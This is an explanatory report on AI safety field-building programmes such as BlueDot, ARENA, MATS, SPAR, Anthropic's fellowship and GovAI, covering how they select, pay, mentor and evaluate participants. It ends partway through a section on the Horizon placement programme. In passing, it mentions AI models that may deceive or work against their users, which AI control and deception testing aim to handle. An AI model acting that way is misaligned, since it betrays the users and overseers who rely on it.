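# Capacity-building organisations in AI safety: their structure, funding and evaluation, and what separates success from failure

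## What these organisations do and how success can be defined

Capacity-building organisations in AI safety mainly produce people who can work on AI safety, rather than research or policy of their own. They run courses, bootcamps, mentored fellowships, student groups and job placements. Many people call them field-building organisations, though some use "field-building" more broadly. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also includes grantmaking, shared offices, conferences and public videos.

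AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, especially on a catastrophic scale. Researchers and engineers study how models arrive at their outputs, test them for dangerous abilities and look for training methods that make them behave as intended. Policy staff work on laws, standards and international agreements. Others manage projects, recruit, and raise and distribute money. Employers find these people surprisingly scarce. According to 80,000 Hours, the think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified candidates applied for a job helping to run it.

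### The stages of entry

Most routes into the field begin with a book, a podcast, a friend, or a student club such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. A course often follows, in which small groups discuss a fixed set of readings. BlueDot Impact, the most prominent organisation at this stage, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Student groups also run their own versions. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by the MIT club MAIA, lasts eight weeks and requires no work outside the weekly meeting.

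People who want to do technical research then need practical skills. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London, trains engineers who already know Python and some university mathematics. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, describes it as more an on-ramp to the research programmes than a research programme itself. People do move from one stage to the next. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports that 66% of the students on a 2022 skills course had already read a book on AI safety, and some had finished an introductory course.

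The next step after learning skills is a supervised project, usually in a fellowship. Fellowships are paid, fixed-term programmes in which participants work under a mentor, who is an established researcher or policy specialist. The best-known technical fellowship is MATS (now Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), while SPAR offers mentored research remotely. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on problems in the field, recommends both programmes to newcomers for a first project. In policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs seasonal fellowships built around a single research project with an expert supervisor, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

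The last stage is a job or a new organisation, and a few programmes now support people at this stage too. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley takes people for five months while they move into full-time safety work or start an organisation, and MATS has added a salaried residency with a track for founders.

Real careers are less orderly. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects accounts from people in the field. Asya Bergal makes grants for such programmes at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. One Harvard student went through nearly the whole sequence: a reading group, a retreat where he met a researcher, MATS, then a job at the organisation that had hosted his MATS project. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, trained in machine learning for years, paused a PhD to do MATS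 in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Another contributor joined the bootcamp as a teaching assistant without having taken it as a student, and had three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in the San Francisco area but stayed six weeks. Bergal chose people whose work seemed important, so the accounts illustrate how people enter the field but can't show how many drop out on the way.

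### Why the training grew up outside universities

In most sciences, a doctorate serves the purpose of all these programmes, but AI safety had few professors to supervise one, and some of its founders doubted that universities suited the work. PabloAMC (2022), in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, recalled that the early community relied on independent centres and lone researchers because it thought academia unready to build a new field. PabloAMC wanted that to change, arguing that peer review forces people to state concrete problems and that academics know how to mentor. In reply, Simon Skade objected that academia is slow and rewards papers on whatever is easy to study with current systems. Steven Byrnes pointed out that companies had made much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and thought each project should be done wherever suited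 it best. Jaime Sevilla answered that well-known interpretability methods had come from universities, and expected graduate students to get better mentoring there on average, though mostly on irrelevant problems.

Nobody in that exchange had data, but both sides agreed that experienced people with time to supervise or assess newcomers were scarce. This scarcity probably explains the programmes' design better than any dislike of universities does. A doctoral supervisor commits to a student for years, whereas the founders of AI Safety Camp proposed to ask advisers for a few hours when a project began and a few more when a draft was ready. Their plan, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), also promised people unsure about research a way to try it without the cost of a master's degree or PhD.

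In 2015, three years before the first AI Safety Camp, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, started a summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. The 2016 edition lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, from undergraduates to assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the series as a valuable way to find staff, as the 2015 programme had yielded one full-time and two part-time researchers. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) announced a fifth edition for August 2019. AI Safety Camp began with a 2018 pilot on Gran Canaria. A discussion under *Human-Aligned AI Summer School* (2018) contrasted it with a summer school of the same period that kept the academic format of lectures and coffee breaks. The camp had long stretches of independent research, no talks by senior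 researchers and no university backing.

Capacity-building organisations also grew out of reading groups. At an open discussion group in Cambridge, England, newcomers lacked the background and regulars learned little, so in 2021 the organisers replaced it with a fixed syllabus and weekly online seminars. That summer, 168 people took part. Around the same time, students at Stanford started MATS as a part-time project. Bootcamps and skills courses multiplied in 2022. Kairos, founded in mid-2024 to support university groups, later took over SPAR and helped launch a residency for generalists, who do organisational work.

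MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that by summer 2026 MATS was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, had also started training people. Anthropic runs a fellows programme whose participants have studied, for example, how one model can pass on a trait to another through apparently meaningless strings of numbers. In November 2026 it was also taking applications for a paid residency for established technical leaders.

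The training itself developed outside universities, but students founded several of the programmes, and campus groups still supply many of the recruits.

### How large the field is

In 2022 about 400 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety, about 300 of them in technical work. By September 2025 the total was about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

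These figures come from a list of 70 technical organisations and 45 others, with an estimated headcount for each. The names came from a search engine and an AI research tool, and most of the other details from the organisations' websites. This method misses people at universities or large companies who do safety research under another label, and it covers Chinese institutes poorly. The list gave one Berkeley centre 10 technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at 18. The list also overcounts in places. It gives a Cambridge institute 25 staff, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the relevant risks, and it includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

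The fivefold rise in non-technical staff may be overstated. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for roughly 290 of the 489 posts on that list, so either they grew very quickly or the earlier count missed many of them. The technical list includes MATS and the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses several programmes, so some of the growth in "technical AI safety" is growth in the organisations that train people for it.

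As of spring 2026, nobody had published a comparable count for that year. Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation expected programmes to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 people in other kinds of work, according to figures quoted by 80,000 Hours. That is about twice the size of the whole field in 2025, although some programmes are part-time and one person may take part in several.

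80,000 Hours also estimates that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now work full-time in AI safety. If the field had 1,100 people, almost all of them would be former BlueDot students. The field has grown since that count, but the likelier explanation is that the two figures are based on different definitions of "AI safety". Any claim about the share of alumni who "work in AI safety" is uncertain for the same reason.

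### Three things people mean by success

The word "success" covers three different claims about a programme, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The simplest definition of success is that the organisation survives and grows: it keeps its funders, fills its places and adds staff. Failure then means closure or slow decline. Growth shows that funders were persuaded and that applicants wanted what was on offer, but it is a poor measure of anything else. Even reach does not always depend on size. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 while it ran what it calls the largest research training programme in the field.

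Success can also mean that alumni publish, win grants and find jobs in the field. The usual measure is the conversion rate, the share of participants who go on to work in AI safety. Failure means that people finish the programme and go back to what they were doing, or keep moving from one fellowship to the next. Organisations favour this measure because they can observe it. The founders of AI Safety Camp set their targets in advance, which few programmes have done so publicly. They wanted three of five teams to leave the camp with initial results and a draft that advisers found promising. Within six months, the research community should consider at least three drafts promising, and within a year at least three participants should have funding or a research post. With about 20 places planned, the last target amounted to roughly one participant in seven. A camp could have met it by admitting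 three people who were about to get funding or posts anyway.

The third claim is that the field is better off than it would have been without the programme. Donors ultimately care about this claim most, and it is much harder to establish. A programme that changes nothing fails by this standard, even if its alumni are talented and its budget keeps growing. A programme can also do harm. According to 80,000 Hours, it can steer people towards less useful work than they would otherwise have chosen, bring in people who do the work badly or alienate allies, or put off the most capable people, who have high standards and good alternatives. 80,000 Hours judges from its own experience that these outcomes are much rarer than good ones, but concedes that people who walked away are hard to survey. It also acknowledges critics who think the whole field has done net harm, for instance by advertising AI's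 economic potential, and on their view recruiting more efficiently would add to that harm.

An organisation can succeed in any one of these three senses without succeeding in the others. For example, a fellowship may change many careers and then close for lack of money, while another may thrive for years while admitting applicants who didn't need its help.

### Counterfactual effect and selection effect

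Two concepts from the evaluation of social programmes give a precise way to distinguish a good programme from one that simply has good alumni. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by who was admitted rather than by what the programme did.

A hypothetical fellowship receives 400 applications and admits 40 people. Two years later, 30 of the 40 work in AI safety, a conversion rate of 75%. Of the 360 applicants it rejected, 36 work in the field, or 10%. The organisers could truthfully say that their fellows were 7.5 times as likely to enter AI safety as the people they rejected.

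But the organisers picked the strongest and keenest applicants. Suppose that 20 of the 40 would have entered the field within two years even if the fellowship had never existed. The gap of 65 percentage points then splits in two:

75 − 10 = (75 − 50) + (50 − 10) = 25 + 40

The fellowship caused 25 points of the gap, or ten careers, and the remaining 40 points are due to selection. If the programme cost $1 million, it spent about $33,000 for each fellow now in the field. The cost per new researcher is $100,000, because the programme brought in only ten of those fellows.

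The result depends on the 50%, which nobody can observe because the same person cannot both attend and not attend. Evaluators have to estimate it or assume it. 80,000 Hours assumes a figure for BlueDot, reasoning that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people around 10% more likely to join the field, the result is equivalent to nearly 100 careers. That total is proportional to a percentage nobody measured, so at 2% it would be nearly 20 careers.

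Even a correct count of extra entrants misses the benefit of bringing forward a career that would have happened anyway. One former GovAI fellow whom Bergal quotes would probably have found a way into AI governance regardless, but credits the fellowship and a grant with making it happen much faster. A yes-or-no measure taken ten years later would show no effect. The count can also overstate the benefit, because the ten extra entrants in the invented fellowship may take posts that ten other people would have filled. The field's gain then depends on how much better they are than the next candidates in line. 80,000 Hours thinks that gap is often large, since some vacancies draw hundreds of applicants of whom only a small fraction have what the employer wants. If that is right, headcount is the wrong measure, because one very strong recruit may be worth more than several adequate ones.

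## How training programmes for researchers and engineers work

Technical AI safety training programmes range from a free 30-hour course to a salaried post that can last two years. They also differ in what participants produce, who chooses the work and how much of an experienced researcher's time each participant gets.

### Courses and student groups

Participants can take BlueDot Impact's free technical course over six intensive days or six weeks. In each of the six units, they read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour video discussion with about eight other participants, led by an expert. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the subjects include interpretability, tests of what models can do, and AI control, which means getting useful work from a model safely even if it may be working against its users. Applicants need a basic understanding of how developers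 train language models, which a separate two-hour course teaches.

Participants in BlueDot Impact's course leave with an overview of the field but no research of their own, and can then apply for a short project with an expert. Staff also pick out promising participants, introduce them to employers and fellowship organisers, and give small grants to people who want to build something. BlueDot now says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so the figure of 7,000 since 2021 is probably out of date.

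University groups teach much the same material to students during term. MAIA divides its reading group into small weekly sections led by experienced teaching assistants. The spring 2026 syllabus started with how neural networks learn, then covered how a model can follow its instructions literally without doing what was intended. Groups like this are easy to copy because they need a reading list and a few well-read discussion leaders rather than senior researchers. In a job advertisement titled *Head of SPAR*, Kairos says its Pathfinder Fellowship helped the number of such groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100, with more than $1.4 million in support.

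### A bootcamp: ARENA

ARENA teaches engineering skills by having people write code together all day. Its eighth edition ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. An optional first week covered the basics of neural networks. Participants then spent one week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and model evaluations. They spent the last week on a small project, and ARENA encourages people to use this to reproduce the results of a published paper. Every evening, participants filled in a two-minute form about their day, and ARENA fed the answers into an algorithm that paired people with the partners they worked with best.

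Applicants to ARENA fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. The organisers look for skill in Python and for signs that a person will work on safety rather than on AI in general, since the same skills are useful for both. They received 571 applications for the eighth edition, up from about 370 for the seventh. Their report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, so the acceptance rate was about 5% or 6%. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. For the ninth edition, in autumn 2026, ARENA paid no stipend but covered travel, visas, housing and food.

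ARENA publishes its exercises, so anyone can study them alone. Participants guessed that covering the material by themselves would have taken 9.6 weeks on average instead of five, but they had just finished a course they enjoyed and hadn't tried the alternative. One participant attributed the benefit more to structure and motivation than to speed. That may be more accurate, since plenty of people could work through a free curriculum but few set aside five weeks to do it. Eight of the 26 participants were not newcomers and came from AI safety jobs, fellowships or independent research in the field.

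### Part-time projects: AI Safety Camp and SPAR

Participants in AI Safety Camp and SPAR work on a real project for three months, online and alongside a job or degree, but the two programmes differ in who leads the projects.

At AI Safety Camp, volunteers propose the projects. For the edition that ran from January to April 2026, prospective leads submitted a plan by late September, discussed it with an organiser, and had three weeks to improve it. The organisers judged only the improved version. They asked how the project would make the world safer and whether a remote team could finish it in three months. They would reject a project if it might speed up AI development more than it helped safety. They then advertised the accepted projects, and each lead chose a team from the applicants. Leads needed some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier training programme, and had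 to give at least ten hours a week. The camp also takes projects that aim to slow or stop AI development, which require experience in organising rather than research.

AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it recruited leads for that edition. In an earlier appeal, it had asked for $230,000 to pay $1,500 to each lead and $1,000 to each team member who said the money would help. It expected to support more than 150 people on up to 40 projects. For the next edition, it has budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

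At SPAR, established researchers lead the projects. A mentor proposes a project, writes the application questions, and decides how many mentees to accept, if any. The mentor supervises for two to ten hours a week, while SPAR handles the administration, requires regular written reports from mentees, and offers grants of up to $30,000 per project for computing and other research costs. The programme ends with a demo day that safety organisations attend. SPAR listed more than 130 projects for spring 2026, most of them needing 5 to 20 hours a week from each mentee, and did not require previous research experience.

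Each SPAR round attracts more than 2,000 applicants for about 400 places, so roughly one in five is accepted. The odds vary widely by project, with the most popular drawing 249 applications in autumn 2025 and the least popular drawing five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* puts the acceptance rate that season at 13% for people who applied to one or two projects and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. People who apply to more projects may also be keener or better prepared, so the extra applications probably don't account for the whole difference.

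### Full-time fellowships

Full-time fellowships pay participants because they have to leave their jobs or studies for several months. At LASR Labs in London, small teams spend 13 weeks taking a project from first idea to a paper. Participants receive £15,000, plus food, office space and help with travel, according to cleverhack. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Cambridge ERA:AI runs a paid ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, with separate tracks for technical safety, governance, and the technical side of governance. The next one starts in January 2027.

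The Astra Fellowship pays $8,400 a month for five months, so fellows have more time to finish a project and look for a job before the money ends than they would in a ten-week programme.

### One participant's path through MATS

MATS is the largest of these fellowships and the most open about how it works. Applications for the cohort starting on 19 January 2027 closed on 6 September 2026. Applicants chose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity, answered written questions about themselves and their interests, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test. For the empirical track, MATS then set one or two standard assessments of coding and research judgement; the coding test alone takes three to five hours. MATS decides who advances through these stages, without input from mentors.

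Software does much of the early sorting of applicants. MATS first reviewed applications centrally for its summer 2026 cohort, after years in which mentors' groups had handled their own. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes how a language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. Of 2,210 applicants, about 600 reached the mentors and about 120 (5.4%) received offers. Applicants may not use a language model to write their answers unless a test explicitly allows it. MATS has used its own data to study whether the scores identify people who later do good research.

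Applicants who pass this stage then apply to particular MATS "streams", each of which is a research agenda with one or more mentors. During October and early November, the mentors read applications, hold interviews, set their own tests and rank the applicants they want, while applicants rank the streams. MATS combines both sets of rankings and sends each successful applicant a single offer, even if several mentors wanted them, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

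A MATS fellow works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and is paid $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all. MATS also provides travel, housing, an office, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Fellows can work remotely if their mentor agrees, but MATS discourages it because fellows learn a lot from one another.

MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes how projects are chosen in that year's autumn cohort, which depends on the stream. In a stream on cybersecurity tests, the mentors set the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. A biosecurity mentor lets fellows define their own projects within broad themes, subject to a veto. At the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, mentor and fellow choose the project together, based on the centre's goals. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects at a dedicated session, and fellows may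 pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try out ideas before they state their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched the chosen project normally becomes its main mentor and has the final say on its key milestones.

Participants usually meet their mentor for an hour a week and send questions by message in between. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center often get two or three hours. One biosecurity mentor offers half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays and warns applicants not to expect help debugging code.

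MATS employs research managers to support fellows, while mentors set the scientific direction. Research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week, track progress and help when a project stalls. They may also comment on a draft paper, give career advice or help with a conference submission. MATS's *Research Manager* mentions that some also join the research team in a supporting role.

The engineer submits a research plan around the middle of the programme and presents her results at a symposium at the end. If she applies for the extension, which lasts 6 to 12 months, reviewers assess both pieces of work without knowing whose they are, and her mentor must endorse her. In recent cohorts MATS accepted about 80% of those who applied for the extension, and it estimates that about 75% of all fellows continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, nearly all fellows apply. The extension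 pays $7,680 a month, a fifth more than the main programme, and fellows run their own projects with much less supervision. It accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS, and the 12-week main programme accounts for the rest.

After that, employers decide whether to hire the engineer. MATS can introduce her to people and help with applications, but the only jobs it can offer are its own. Her mentor may well have one to offer. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often go on to Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, but this figure has the same problems of selection and definition as conversion rates in general.

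### Fellowships run by companies

Anthropic's fellowship resembles MATS in its daily work, but Anthropic runs the programme, supplies the mentors and is the most likely employer afterwards. Fellows work full-time for four months in Berkeley or London. They choose a project and a mentor through a matching process, then run experiments that fit Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic pays them $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. They mostly use openly available models and public interfaces rather than the company's internal systems, which makes it easier to publish their findings. In earlier cohorts, more than 80% of fellows produced papers.

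Anthropic's programme pays more than twice the MATS rate, although MATS also provides free housing. It is also harder to get into than MATS. cleverhack repeats an estimate from May 2026 that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be 30 or 40 people. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, but with so few places, many of those accepted probably have at least one of these.

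Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows later joined its staff to work on safety, so the four-month fellowship also serves as a job trial for the company. Independent programmes can place people anywhere, but a company has an obvious reason to hire the best fellows itself, and opinions differ on whether that helps or hurts the field. The fellowship has also widened beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the round starting in January 2027: safety, security, the performance of machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Work on performance and reinforcement learning can make models more capable as well as safer, so not every fellow can now be counted as a new safety researcher.

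### Longer and better-paid places

MATS offered fellows $15,000 for the 12 weeks of its summer 2026 programme, or $1,250 a week, and kept that rate in the autumn. The January 2027 cohort will get 28% more, though cleverhack's November 2026 directory still lists the old rate. Computing budgets also grew from $12,000 per fellow in the summer. The MATS announcement for winter 2027 lists $8,000 a month for non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 a month for technical ones. The current application page lists a computing budget of $24,000 for 12 weeks, which matches the non-technical rate.

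The larger change is the new residencies for people who can already lead their own research. The MATS Residency, whose first intake starts in early 2027, will take up to 30 people a year, each for 6 to 24 months. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* lists pay of $155,000 to $285,000 a year, no preset limit on computing, and up to $25,000 towards relocation. Residents propose their own work and review progress with MATS about every 12 weeks. They can also consult advisers from companies and government institutes, whom MATS describes as "a resource, not a line of oversight".

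Each of the residency's three tracks substitutes for something that established fields have. The Bridge track serves experienced researchers from other subjects, such as a machine-learning professor on sabbatical, and MATS alumni who can't yet take a job at a frontier lab. MATS warns that this track is unsuitable for anyone new to research. The Anchor track is a two-year research post for people who would otherwise consider a PhD or a postdoctoral position. The Incubation track is for founders.

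Applicants to the residency send a plan, a sample of their best work and two references. The residency team decides, consulting advisers when that seems useful. Founders must also state what they will test in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them stop. MATS asks every applicant what they would do if they didn't get a place. Few programmes collect such direct evidence about their counterfactual effect, though applicants have a reason to make the alternative sound worse than it is.

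Other organisations have also moved towards more senior participants. Anthropic's residency for established technical leaders lasts from six weeks to six months. ARENA used to draw heavily on mid-career software engineers. Its 2026 group was its most academically senior, with 12 of the 26 members holding doctorates or working towards them.

The applicant pool at MATS doesn't clearly show the same shift. The share of applicants with doctorates appears to have fallen from 28% to 8% between the last two cohorts that MATS analysed, but the percentages for the later cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop may reflect a change in how the form recorded education. The trends in length and pay also have exceptions. The autumn 2026 MATS programme lasted only ten weeks, and AI Safety Camp had no stipends to offer the year MATS announced salaries of up to $285,000. Much of the entry level still depends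 on volunteers, even though the field has added well-paid places at the top.

### Shared offices

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) houses ARENA and LASR Labs in the same building as Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and independent researchers. Constellation has a similar role in Berkeley, where it runs Astra alongside its research centre.

A shared office gives newcomers access to experts without a formal appointment. ARENA's participants rated the LISA environment 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field at lunch and dinner. By the end of the course, two participants were in hiring processes that resulted directly from being there. Four complained that crowding made it hard to concentrate. The ratings come from people who had travelled to London, so they don't measure how much remote participants miss.

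### How the designs differ

| Programme | Length and place | Who chooses the project | What participants receive | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot technical course | 6 days or 6 weeks, online | No project | Free teaching | – |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, London | Participant, in the last week | Travel, housing, food | About 5% |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, online | Volunteer project lead | No stipend in 2026 | – |
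| SPAR | 3 months, online | Mentor | Grants for research costs | About 20% |
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | Depends on the mentor | $1,600 a week, housing, food | 4–7% |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, Berkeley or London | Settled through matching | $3,850 a week | About 1.6% |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months, three cities | Resident | $155,000–285,000 a year | Up to 30 people a year |

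When mentors choose the project, they get help with work that already matters to them. SPAR presents this as a reason for mentors to take part, and adds that many mentors invite mentees back or hire them. Participants learn how to carry out research but get less practice in deciding what is worth studying. AI Safety Camp lets people with only a little experience choose and lead projects, so they practise that judgement early, but with a higher risk of choosing a poor question. Its organisers seem aware of the risk, as they plan to examine research assumptions more rigorously when they review applications. MATS tries to combine the two approaches by starting fellows on closely supervised work and giving them more independence in the extension.

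Remote programmes reach people whom in-person programmes miss. Someone with a job in Delhi can give SPAR ten hours a week but can't easily move to Berkeley for three months. AI Safety Camp deliberately recruits outside London and the San Francisco area. In-person programmes offer the conversations that ARENA's participants valued highly, but they involve paying for flights, visas and rent. The two kinds of programme attract different people, so comparing their alumni would reveal little about whether location matters.

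Pay affects who can apply. A stipend matters less to a student with free evenings than to an engineer with a mortgage, and programmes without one tend to attract people who are young, well off or already employed. ARENA covers all of its participants' costs but doesn't pay them, which works for a five-week programme but would be much harder to sustain over five months.

Programmes also have to choose between breadth and selectivity. A part-time programme can accept people it is unsure about, since a bad match wastes only a few hours a week. A fellowship that provides housing, a stipend and thousands of dollars' worth of computing has to be more selective. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants, so it must reject many who would have done well. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places and that the gap between an acceptance and a rejection can be small.

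### Why mentors' time limits growth

The growth of MATS is limited by mentors' time rather than by applicants, whose number rose by 70% between the last two cohorts it analysed. The programme has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so a typical mentor has one or two fellows. Doubling the number of fellows while giving each an hour with a mentor every week would take 120 more hours of mentors' time a week, not counting the time spent reading drafts and applications. Mentors also have their own research to do at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a university. More funding can provide another building within months, but a good mentor has usually spent years in research, and the whole field had only about 600 technical staff in 2025.

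Programmes use mentors' scarce hours in different ways. SPAR's 130 mentors take about 400 mentees, or about three each. If a mentor divides two to ten hours a week equally among three mentees, each gets between 40 minutes and a little over three hours, at least as much as many MATS fellows get. But a SPAR mentee works 5 to 20 hours a week, while a MATS fellow works 40. An hour of a mentor's time therefore tends to support more research in a full-time fellowship, which is one good argument for paying stipends.

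The simplest way to save mentors' time is to screen out weak applications before mentors see them, as MATS now does centrally. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also selects people through a trial. MATS (2025) announced that about 32 people would join his stream for a five-week online trial in February 2026, and that about eight of them would continue to the 12-week programme in the summer. A trial like this lets a mentor judge people by their work instead of their applications. The 24 or so who don't continue still get some training, but they have to commit several weeks without getting a place in the summer programme.

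Mentors also share the work. Those in the Anthropic stream use one application, supervise some projects jointly and maintain common research tools. One biosecurity mentor expects a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from his group to give fellows feedback about once a week. Research managers take over planning and coordination, and where participants work in teams, as at LASR Labs, a mentor can advise several people in one conversation. MATS says it moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. This makes fuller use of its offices and staff, but each new cohort needs as many mentor hours as the last.

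Another approach is to let people mentor earlier in their careers. SPAR accepts mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage PhD student or someone who has finished MATS, and AI Safety Camp accepts project leads who have completed a single programme. The supply of mentors then grows as more people graduate. However, people with a year's experience may pass on habits and research questions that a more senior mentor would have corrected. SPAR guards against this by asking junior mentors to stay close to subjects they already work on, while senior academics and lab staff may propose anything within its remit.

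Residencies save the most mentor time per participant because residents hardly need supervision. Newcomers still need a mentor, so residencies do little for them. The main contribution of residencies to easing the mentor shortage may come later, if enough former residents stay in the field and mentor fellows themselves.

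## How programmes for policy staff work

Programmes for policy staff follow two main designs. In a research fellowship, the fellow spends about three months on a policy question under a supervisor, usually at a think tank. In a placement, the programme finds someone a full-time job in a legislature, government agency or think tank and often pays the salary, while the host decides what the person works on.

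GovAI, IAPS and the governance track at Cambridge ERA:AI follow the first design. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress follow the second; TechCongress places technologists in the US Congress for 10 to 12 months. In Europe, the Talos Network trains people in EU policy and arranges paid placements, mostly at think tanks. All these programmes call their participants "fellows", so the term covers both someone writing a report in London and someone preparing a senator for a hearing.

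### A research fellowship: GovAI

GovAI planned two fellowships in London for 2026, starting in January and June, and one in Washington over the summer. It expected about 100 fellows over the year. It lists 36 in the winter group in London, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 16 in Washington, which would leave about 48 for London in the summer.

Few applicants get in. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. It gives the number of fellows as 74 in one place and 81 in another. If every application was for the fellowship, GovAI admitted fewer than one in 200, a far lower rate than at MATS. But GovAI has no degree requirement and the first form takes little effort to submit, so many applications may have been weak.

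Applicants to GovAI's London research track who pass the written stage take a 20-minute automated test, then a paid work test and an interview. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lists the selection criteria, including clear writing, sound judgement about which questions to pursue, and comfort in expressing uncertainty.

Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. Fellows explore the field for the first two weeks, then settle on a proposal with the supervisor's advice. They then work on their own project, meet the supervisor every week and present unfinished work to one another. Research managers help them decide what to write and for whom. The result can be a journal article, or an op-ed or blog post, which a busy official is more likely to read.

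GovAI's researchers study questions that a government might ask. Amelia Michael, who held one of its year-long visiting posts, compared the total cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. She found that the costs were similar, which suggests that American companies have other reasons to build in the Gulf.

The Washington fellowship has the same structure but a more political setting. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* describes it as bipartisan and invites people of different political backgrounds. Congressional staff and think-tank researchers already in the city may be able to join part-time. Fellows received $21,000 for 12 weeks, compared with £12,000 in London. GovAI can sponsor visas for London but not for Washington, so the Washington fellowship is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States.

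In summer 2026 GovAI added an applied track for people seeking jobs in communications, operations, fundraising or programme management, which employers in the field struggle to fill. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offered fellows projects of their own choice, though outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also ended up submitting projects. For the round starting in January 2027, GovAI and its partners propose the projects. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* gives examples of past work: organising a series of events, planning publicity for a safety organisation, and automating an organisation's routine tasks. The change probably makes the work more useful to partners, who also get three months to assess a possible recruit, but it gives fellows less freedom to pick a project that suits them.

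IAPS also has research and applied tracks, but its fellows usually join work that their supervisor is already doing, and only a few bring independent projects. The supervisor makes the final decision on whether to take a fellow. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a programme that begins with two weeks together in Washington, followed by ten weeks there, in London or at home. IAPS expects to take up to 45 people and pays $18,000, or $24,000 to senior fellows, plus $3,000 for those based in either city. More than half of the last group extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks.

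IAPS's fellows range widely in seniority. Dave Banerjee wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and hidden loyalties, and is now a researcher at IAPS. Yvette Bourcicot, who had already been a senior civilian official in the US Army, helped a partner organisation support the implementation of state AI safety laws. Another fellow had completed MATS, so some people use these programmes to move from technical work into policy.

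GovAI's year-long visiting posts for Research Scholars are closer to the placement design. GovAI supported 15 Research Scholars in 2025 and seconded some of its staff to outside bodies such as the UK's technology department and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Someone on secondment sees how officials make decisions, which is hard to learn by writing reports for them.

### A placement, step by step: Horizon

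Remco Zwetsloot co-founded Horizon to give technical people the policy experience that would make them less risky to hire. He had earlier helped recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and employers found it safer to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Zwetsloot gave this account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

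Applications for Horizon's latest round were due on 30 August 2026. Applicants first answered written questions, and later stages include interviews, references and a short paid work test. Applicants need knowledge of a technology such as AI or biotechnology but no policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which sets out three phases.

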